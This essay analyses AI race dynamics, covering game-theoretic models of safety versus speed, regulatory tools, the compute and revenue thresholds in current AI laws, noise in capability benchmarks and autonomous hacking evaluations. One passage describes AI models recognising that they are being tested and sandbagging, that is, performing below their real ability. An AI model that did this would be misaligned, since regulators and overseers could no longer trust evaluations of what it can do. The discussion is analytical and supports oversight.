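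These cases make the argument clearer but are weak evidence for it. The researchers chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. The missile case also fits badly, because much of the American response was to build more of an existing weapon, which the paper elsewhere treats as a different kind of race.

In their account of the atomic bomb, decisiveness changed during a single race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that the bomb would work. The United States spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Fear of a German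 bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany was not close to having one.

Being ahead on a single release doesn't seem very decisive in frontier AI. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each won some tests, and both could find customers. By this reasoning, publishing accurate information about who is ahead should usually make the race safer. The argument would reverse if competitors came to believe that a small lead could become permanent, for instance because an AI system could help build its successor faster.

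Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This is closer to frontier AI, where OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents in 2026 although neither had won the race.

Information has a different effect when competitors can respond to each other over time. In the September paper by Fudenberg and Koh, secrecy makes cheating more tempting. If the safe pace is half of full speed and new AI models stay secret for six months, a firm that cheats by working at full speed gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. Firms can keep to the safe pace however long secrets last if the danger is high enough, but at intermediate levels of danger they can do so only if secrets come out quickly.

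In this model, restraint can also begin when rivals are nearly equal. A leader that fears disaster may stop and let its rival catch up, and the two then advance together at the pace of safety research. This can't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team makes only one decision. Developers release several AI models a year and watch each other closely, so a model with repeated decisions seems the better guide, and it supports openness. However, equal rivals have less time to respond if one of them cheats.

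### When a pause becomes rational

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest alone would lead two states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, with catastrophic results for both. The 15% is an assumption, loosely based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

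Armstrong and colleagues count a disaster as no worse than the worst possible defeat. Roussel and colleagues let it be much worse. They measure its cost against the benefit of winning safely, so a cost of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Depending on that cost and the capability gap, the states end up in one of four situations:

- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
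- In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Two equal states compete in a winner-take-all contest. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. With the paper's main settings, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance to 82%. If losing control is valued at −1, each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, so racing is worth about 0.57 and the state races. If losing control is valued at −2, each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, so racing is worth about 0.45 and the state does better by pausing.

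That calculation assumes that the other state pauses. If a state pauses while an equally capable rival races, its chance of winning drops to 18%, so it must fear catastrophe much more to pause alone. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. If both states make the same choice, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.2 gives it 88%. The paper's formulas give the thresholds below.

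| Lead | Both racing is stable if losing control costs less than | Both pausing is stable if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The middle column shows why near-parity favours racing. Two equally capable states can remain stuck in a race even if both think losing control would be eight times as bad as winning would be good. A state with a lead of 0.2 would stop racing at a much lower ratio, because racing against a paused rival would raise its chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, which isn't worth much extra danger.

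But the last column shows the opposite effect. Equally matched competitors can sustain a joint pause once the cost exceeds 1.6, whereas a lead of 0.2 raises that threshold to 3.6. The threshold rises because the laggard would triple its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%, by racing while the leader pauses. At costs between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is the Subversion outcome.

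An agreement therefore helps most when the competitors are close in capability. If two equal states put the cost at 5, they could either race or pause, depending on what each expects the other to do, and a treaty that both believed in could get them to pause. If one state had a lead of 0.2 and the cost were 2, the laggard would break the same treaty unless it got something else in return or faced a penalty.

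Luck and smaller stakes also make a pause easier here. If the outcome of the race is twice as uncertain, two equal competitors remain stuck in a race only up to a cost of 2.2, and they can sustain a joint pause once the cost reaches 0.8. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds are 5.9 and 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, so a pause may be closer than most people think. Their evidence for this is weaker. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. None of this shows how much weight a government would give to losing control when it had to choose. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute,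 which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The model is simple, as the paper acknowledges. Two states decide once, know the exact capability gap, and can only pause or race. They have no middle option, such as continuing development with more safety work. That option matters a great deal for rules on frontier AI because most proposals for a safety floor would let development continue.

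### How people behaved in an experimental race

All of these models assume players who calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies real people instead. It analyses the choices of 338 of the participants recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But each Unsafe choice the winner had made raised the chance of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. If the winner had chosen Unsafe every time, that chance reached its maximum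 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and people's taste for risk, measured in a separate choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both hypotheses failed. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under either cap. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

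The game's rules may explain why the higher cap made so little difference. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even with a 90% cap, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback.

The clearest other pattern was that players responded to each other. If a player's rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would do the same in the next round were roughly twice as high. This matches the case in the two-firm example where an accident is costly and each firm does best by copying the other.

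The finding in the paper's title is less secure. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. But this result is barely statistically significant when the analysis controls for each player's first choice, and it isn't significant without that control. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern was, if anything, the opposite. Players also fell behind because of their own and their rivals' earlier choices, not by random assignment, so the analysis can't separate the effect of being behind from the habits that led to it. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these later results are exploratory and don't establish causes.

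The game also leaves out the risk to rivals and outsiders that makes the AI race worrying. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the results can't show whether people would hold back to protect others, or whether a shared danger would make them more willing to stop together. Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, so there was no comparison group without a rival. Because both players could see the exact gap throughout, the experiment can't test the effect of uncertainty. With only two players, it also can't show whether a third competitor would make the others more or less reckless, and the theoretical models differ on this point.

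## How a common rule can remove the reward for cutting corners

If a minimum safety standard binds every developer, none of them loses its place to the others by following it, as in the earlier example of three developers that all release three months later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same effect in reverse: when all the companies cut safety work, they all invest less in it than they would prefer, and their relative positions hardly change.

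The two-team race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, shows how much a legal minimum safety level could achieve. With a capability gap of 0.1, an enmity of 0.5 and no rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If a law requires a safety level of 0.9 and both teams obey, the risk drops to 10%, and the leader stays 0.1 ahead because the law lowers both scores equally. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The laggard should want the law too, even though it is sure to lose, because it also benefits when the leader's AI works and its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.45.

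In Gan's three-lab example, a common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than one lab acting alone. If one lab cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a rule held all three to that level, the probability would fall to 6%.

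### What a penalty has to outweigh

The leader has no reason to break the law as long as the laggard obeys it. It wins anyway, and lowering its safety level would only make a disaster more likely. The laggard is in a different position. If it is behind by a gap D, it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety level by slightly more than D. Its AI then works with a probability of about the floor minus D. If it had complied, it would have received (1 − e) × floor. So its gain from cheating is about

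(floor − D) − (1 − e) × floor = e × floor − D.

The expected penalty (the chance of detection times the fine) must be larger than this gain. With a floor of 0.9 and e = 0.5, the formula gives these figures, where 1 is the value of winning safely.

| Gap D | Safety level at which the laggard overtakes | Gain from cheating | Fine needed if detection is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | just under 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
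| 0.2 | just under 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | just under 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A company close behind the leader gains more by cheating and can do it with a smaller violation, which inspectors are probably less likely to notice. If the chance of detection at a gap of 0.1 were only 25%, the fine would have to be 1.4 to deter cheating, which is more than winning is worth and perhaps more than the company could pay. Regulators therefore need stronger enforcement against smaller violations when companies are nearly level.

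The gain from cheating is zero when the floor equals D ÷ e, which is the safety level the leader would choose without any law. A floor without a penalty is therefore useless in this model, because it either requires what the leader would do anyway or gives the laggard a reason to break it. An expected penalty of P makes floors up to (D + P) ÷ e sustainable, so it raises safety as much as an equally large increase in the lead. With a gap of 0.1 and e = 0.5, an expected penalty of 0.1 doubles the sustainable safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Reducing enmity also shrinks the gain from cheating. At e = 0.2, the same laggard gains only 0.08 by breaking a floor of 0.9.

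This calculation is an illustration derived from the race model, and Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss floors or fines. It assumes two teams that each decide once, know the exact gap between them and start at the floor. It also assumes that any lead, however small, wins everything, that safety slows both teams equally, and that a cheat pays the expected penalty whatever happens next. If the team behind was unsure of the gap, it would have to cut safety further to be confident of winning, which would make cheating less attractive and easier to spot. But a leader that wrongly believed it was behind might also cheat.

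In other models, a lead also has less effect on who wins. Gan assumes that a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all three were tied. On that assumption, a secret advance of a few weeks would still be worth something, but much less than in the table.

The penalty can come from a rival firm instead of a government. In the September model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows the other would respond to any breach by racing from then on. This threat works if both firms expect to earn more by pacing together than by racing together, and if neither can hide its progress for long.

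### Why a floor may not slow the race

A safety floor leaves developers free to speed up in other ways. In Gan's calculation, a rule raises the share of computing power that each of three labs uses for safety from 5% to 25%. Because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous, the labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but a rule that also limited capability research would reduce it to 4%.

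The size of this rebound is doubtful. A lab that uses 25% of its computing power for safety and 75% for research has none left for paying customers, and labs in Gan's model can do this only because the model leaves out income from customers. The direction is still plausible, since drivers with better brakes may drive faster. A government that wants more time as well as more testing would have to limit the pace of development directly.

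Gan also considers a way to remove the reward for speed without limiting speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, and each would take the whole danger of its own research into account. In the model, labs would then slow to the pace that is best for all of them. Real open releases fall well short of this because they come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

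### When a rule helps and when it does harm

The argument so far depends on more safety being worth having. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine when it is. In their model, developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize. A careful developer pays a safety cost in each round and advances one step. A developer that cuts corners pays nothing and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. If a developer wins after cutting corners throughout, it risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

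When the prize is large and close, two thresholds determine the outcome. If every developer cuts corners, races finish v times as fast, so developers collect prizes v times as often but lose some to setbacks. One threshold is therefore a setback chance of 1 − 1/v, above which developers as a group do better by being careful.

The calculation is different for an individual developer. If it is careful, it gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against one that cuts corners. If it cuts corners, it gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against another that cuts corners. Averaged over both kinds of rival, a developer that cuts corners wins three times as much as a careful one, and does so v times as fast. Developers therefore become careful on their own only if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3v).

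If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast (v = 1.5), the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of a setback | What developers do without a rule | What is best for them as a group | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cutting corners | Suppresses useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Being careful | Helps |
| Above 78% | Act carefully | Being careful | Needless |

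If cutting corners brings only a 10% gain in speed, a rule helps in the range from 9% to 70%. The upper limit rises with more competitors, because one developer that cuts corners can beat all the careful ones.

The model also shows that a penalty can fail if it is small compared with the final prize. In one example, inspectors catch corner-cutting half the time, and a developer that is caught loses its income for that round. With a 60% chance of a setback, developers still cut corners, because the final prize is so much larger than one round's income. A fine based on a developer's current sales could fail for the same reason if the developer expects a much larger reward for winning.

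When the prize is far away, income from each round matters more and the threat of detection deters developers from cutting corners. Han and colleagues find that developers can then become too careful, in which case a government should monitor them less and encourage some risk-taking.

These results suit ordinary commercial failures better than catastrophes, because the calculation of what is "best" counts only the developers' own gains. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer's setback hurts the others. The thresholds for a short race didn't change, but that version still leaves out harm to the public. Few people would accept a 30% chance of a disaster so that AI companies could finish their work one and a half times as fast. Once outsiders can get hurt, a rule becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33%.

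### Rewards and voluntary pledges

A regulator that doesn't know the risk can't tell which row of the table applies. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares two responses to this problem. In its extension of the model, careful developers can slow down a rival that cuts corners or speed up one that is careful, but either action also slows the developer that takes it. Developers could slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and speed one up by sharing knowledge or staff.

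In the middle range of risk, where developers cut corners although they would all do better by being careful, punishment usually works better than rewards. It can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. But very effective punishment also makes developers careful when the risk is low, which holds back useful work. Rewards don't have this side effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and strong sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. Their advice for unknown risks aims to avoid losing innovation, but being too lenient could be the worse mistake if those risks include an irreversible catastrophe.

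*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to avoid estimating the risk in advance. Developers choose whether to sign a pledge to act safely, and the other signatory or an outside institution punishes only those that sign and then break it. The pledge takes effect only if both developers sign. If one refuses, the other cuts corners, so refusing brings no advantage over a signatory.

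In the model, developers behave much as a well-informed regulator would want. When the risk is low, most refuse the pledge and work fast. In the lower part of the middle range, most sign the pledge, keep it and punish those who break it. At higher risks, they are careful without a pledge. But if punishment is weak, some sign and then cheat.

The White House accord of September 2026 includes the pledge but no penalties for breaking it. Even with penalties, a voluntary system would exempt any developer that refused to sign. That exemption does little harm if a reckless developer mostly endangers itself, as in the model, but it is a serious gap if the developer endangers everyone.

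### Slowing down when harm may be irreversible

Some mistakes can't be corrected after the harm occurs. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might cause a disaster. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will happen, and if it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back.

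Waiting is useful because it gives information about whether a disaster is likely. In the paper's worked example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster lies ahead, and if one does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. The economy should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up as a disaster comes to seem less likely. In the example, a disaster costs between one and five times the output of each affected sector, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

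If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a better technology spreads more slowly because its power to do damage grows along with its usefulness. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

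Private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first. A government could change the order by letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely and barring high-risk sectors from using it until a set date, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox.

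One objection to delay is that it forgoes benefits. *Radical Optionality* illustrates the appeal of this objection with nuclear energy, where overregulation arguably deprived the world of a large supply of cheap, clean power. People can die because they lack a medicine or a power source, and these deaths are harder to count than deaths from accidents. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption may be right if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. They also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not it uses the technology. If society learns mainly from use, it learns less during a long wait, and a few early trials would be better.

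The model is also limited because it describes the use of a technology, while much of the danger from frontier AI could arise during development. It has a single economy with no rivals, so it leaves out what a country that waits could lose to one that doesn't. The argument for going slowly is therefore strongest for a rule that covers all the leading countries. The figures of 40 and 60 years are best treated as examples of how the reasoning works.

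### What each kind of rule must observe

Governments can change a developer's incentives in several ways, and each requires different information.

| Instrument | What the authority must observe | When it acts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | Each developer's safety effort | During development | Effort may not make the model safe |
| Liability | The harm and whose model caused it | After the harm | The company may be unable to pay |
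| Licensing | That a model exists and whether it is safe enough | Before training or release | Reliable tests may not exist |
| Tax | How much a model is used and the expected damage to outsiders | During use | Estimates of the damage are very uncertain |

An auditor can check compliance with a safety floor using the most ordinary kind of information: how many people worked on safety, how much computing power they used and which tests they ran. But a developer can meet the requirement by running useless tests, or by relabeling work it would have done anyway as safety work. Relabeling is easy because some research makes a model both safer and more useful.

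Courts can assess liability after the damage has happened, so nobody has to forecast it. But liability works poorly when the damage exceeds the company's assets or when nobody can trace it to one model. A laggard with little money also has more reason to take risks than a rich leader and less to lose in court. Acemoglu and Lensman raise a related doubt about taxes that a government collects only after a disaster. Companies may not believe that the government would collect them, because by then companies will already have stopped using the technology wherever they can, and the tax would no longer change what they do.

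A tax during use avoids that problem but requires a forecast of the technology's growth. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the right tax equals the expected damage that the company would not bear itself. Their example's starting values can be applied to a sector where a disaster would cost society four times the sector's output and the company twice that output. The tax should then be about 71% of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500% if it grows by 3.8%. Few governments can forecast growth that precisely. A sandbox requires only a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous.

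Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was toxic, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) tells this history and proposes a similar system for frontier AI, modelled mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft.

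Under the proposal, a developer would need permission before starting a training run above a large compute threshold. It would have to describe the model, estimate how its capabilities would grow during training, and show that its safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would monitor the run and agree with the developer on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and could release the model only if it passed. The licence would also set conditions for safe use.

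A toxicity test for the strep medicine already existed, but the company hadn't run it. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of equivalents for AI among its main challenges: nobody has a complete set of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to prove that a model meets them. Licensing can also disturb the order among developers that a common rule is supposed to preserve. If two developers are a few weeks apart and the regulator takes a month longer to review the leader's application, the other developer may overtake it.

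A developer can also use a model only inside the company, where it may help build the next one. A regulator that checks models only when they go on sale would miss such a model. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends oversight from early development onward, as well as better ways to track large uses of computing power and stronger protection for employees who report violations.

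## Deciding which models a rule covers when capability is hard to measure

Regulators cannot enforce a safety floor or a licensing rule until the law defines which models it covers. The main possible triggers for a legal duty are the compute used in training, the size of the developer, and the model's results in capability evaluations. Compute and developer size are easy to check but only loosely related to danger. Capability evaluations come closer to measuring danger, but their results are much less exact than they look.

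### The triggers in current laws

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Because the presumption can be wrong in either direction, a developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it because of its capabilities or reach.

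California set its threshold ten times higher. The law, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Any developer above that threshold must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds after amendments in 2026.

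| Law | Training compute | Developer's size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No revenue test | The Commission can designate a model below the compute line |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Each large developer sets its own danger thresholds |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California |

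A training run on 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU's compute threshold in about three days and the American one in about 29.

### How compute and size go wrong

Under SB 53, California's officials should consider three things when they review these definitions: whether a developer can work out in advance if the law covers it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute and revenue do well by these standards because developers plan training runs before starting them, chip purchases and cloud use leave records, and accountants already audit revenue.

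But neither figure measures danger. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights active for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made American technology shares fall sharply in January 2025.

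Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is one way to get more ability from less compute. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. A compute threshold can also err in the other direction by covering a weak model whose developer wasted compute on poor data. The burden on that developer is small if the rule requires it to publish a report, but large if it must obtain a licence.

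A revenue test misses a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and nothing on sale. California's test is meant to spare small companies. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes that answered the bill's opponents, so the figure is partly the result of bargaining. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

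Which models a law covers also depends on how it combines its triggers. California imposes the heavier duties only on developers that meet both tests, so it misses every model that either test misses. The European Commission can add models below the EU's compute threshold, so the law should miss fewer dangerous ones, but developers can't be sure beforehand whether it will cover their models. The Commission also needs evidence for each decision, and much of it has to come from capability evaluations.

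### How noisy a test score is

Suppose a rule puts the heaviest duties on the most capable model, and two rivals take a test of 200 tasks. One solves 60% of them and the other 65%. A different set of 200 tasks would have produced slightly different scores. Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, which for the difference between the two scores is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048,

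or 4.8 percentage points. The gap of 5 points is only about one standard error, and the usual requirement is about two. Even if the models' true success rates are exactly 60% and 65%, the weaker one will come out ahead about one time in seven.

A regulator that wants to tell them apart reliably needs more tasks. By convention, "reliably" means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference between equal models (95% confidence) and having an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). The corresponding multiples of the standard error are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8. Each model must then attempt

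2.8² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470 tasks.

Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large requires about four times as many tasks. The tasks also have to be independent, so 20 versions of the same puzzle don't count as 20 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number needed. If the models get different results on only 15% of them, fewer than 500 tasks are enough.

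Tests of dangerous abilities are usually much smaller, because experts have to build each task. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, only eight of them at expert level. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. With 19 tasks, the standard error in the example above would be almost 16 points.

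### What a single score leaves out

Adding tasks doesn't help if the score combines abilities that a rule should treat separately. Epoch AI's index merges the results of many tests into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave the two models overall scores of 169 and 166, changes of three and two points that are as large as the lead.

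The next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, diverged much further. They were roughly level on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded six models on these tasks against the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task.

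A month earlier, their predecessors had tied at 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The paper gives some reasons why benchmark scores and performance on real work diverge: benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The October round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. One task going from no marks to full marks would move the average by nine points, so a 17-point gap is suggestive but far from conclusive.

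*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ranks the same two models in the opposite order. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper also calculates how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

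Requiring 16 correct answers in a row widened small differences between models. Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% on a single try, about four points behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%, but 73.7% on 16 in a row, 19 points behind Astra's 92.4%. Reasoning time also affected scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35% on the consistency measure with little time to reason and 68% with a lot. These scores don't represent ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one recent model had answered incorrectly, and nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Still, a regulator who had to name the leader in November 2026 would have got a different answer from each test.

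For a rule about dangerous abilities, consistency is often the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker can try again. A model that breaks into a network on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Consistency matters more for a model that checks prescriptions, where an occasional failure may kill someone. A law that refers to a capability score has to specify whether the score measures consistency or the chance of succeeding at least once, as well as how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets.

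### Tests that models recognize, and models that outsiders can't test

An artificial setup can reveal to an AI model that it is being tested, and the model may then act more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. It may also perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This can happen without anything like a human motive, because a model that was rewarded in training for good behavior in situations that look like tests may have learned to behave well only in those situations.

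Developers' incentives can distort results in the same direction. A company wants high scores in its advertising, but it would rather have its model score low on a test that triggers expensive duties. It can influence the result without cheating, because a model's score depends on how much effort the testers put into prompts, tools and computing time. The AI Security Institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its comparison because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

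A success in a test of dangerous ability is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a well-built test network has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, or the testers may have stopped too early. A cautious rule would treat a model as dangerous until the developer had good evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI applied a version of this to its forthcoming Astra model. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, so it scaled up tests of its safeguards to suit that level.

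Unreleased models leave another gap in the evidence, because outside testers mostly rank models they can buy or download. If the leader holds each model back for three months and its rival releases immediately, a comparison of release dates will understate the lead by three months. California should learn something about unreleased models from the reports it receives on internal use, but those reports are confidential by law, so they won't improve public rankings.

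### How far behind China is

All these problems affect estimates of the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI used its general index to estimate an average gap of seven months, and a gap of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Estimates of the gap in hacking ability are different.

| Estimate | Chinese model | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
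| AI Security Institute, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, index of cyber tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The type of test explains part of the difference. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated attack that requires 32 sequential steps, it only got as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. The AI Security Institute considers these simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Mantell and Stewart similarly warn that some scores on Epoch's cyber index are based on only a few tests.

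The estimate also depends on how analysts convert scores into months. They find an earlier American model with a similar score and count the time since its release. Models come out at irregular intervals, so the result can shift by a month or two depending on which model is the closest match. An average over several years also measures something different from a snapshot of this year's best model. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, but an estimate for open-weight models doesn't automatically apply to Chinese models, or vice versa.

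More importantly, these figures show how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index in October, when the leaders had 171. The AI Security Institute found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months through most of 2025, but warned that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

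This uncertainty would make a relative rule hard to apply. If a treaty exempted models more than six months behind the frontier, GLM-5.2 would have been covered based on the short tasks but exempt based on the simulated networks.

### Rules that don't rank anyone

Supporters of regulation have a good reply to much of this, which is that a law can set an absolute danger threshold without having to establish who is ahead. Such a threshold also suits the law's purpose better, because a model that can hack into a bank doesn't become safer when a rival overtakes it.

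In its safety framework, for example, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

A test in late 2026 came close to checking the second condition. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. In April, the first model to complete an older,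 much easier network had succeeded in only three of the institute's ten attempts.

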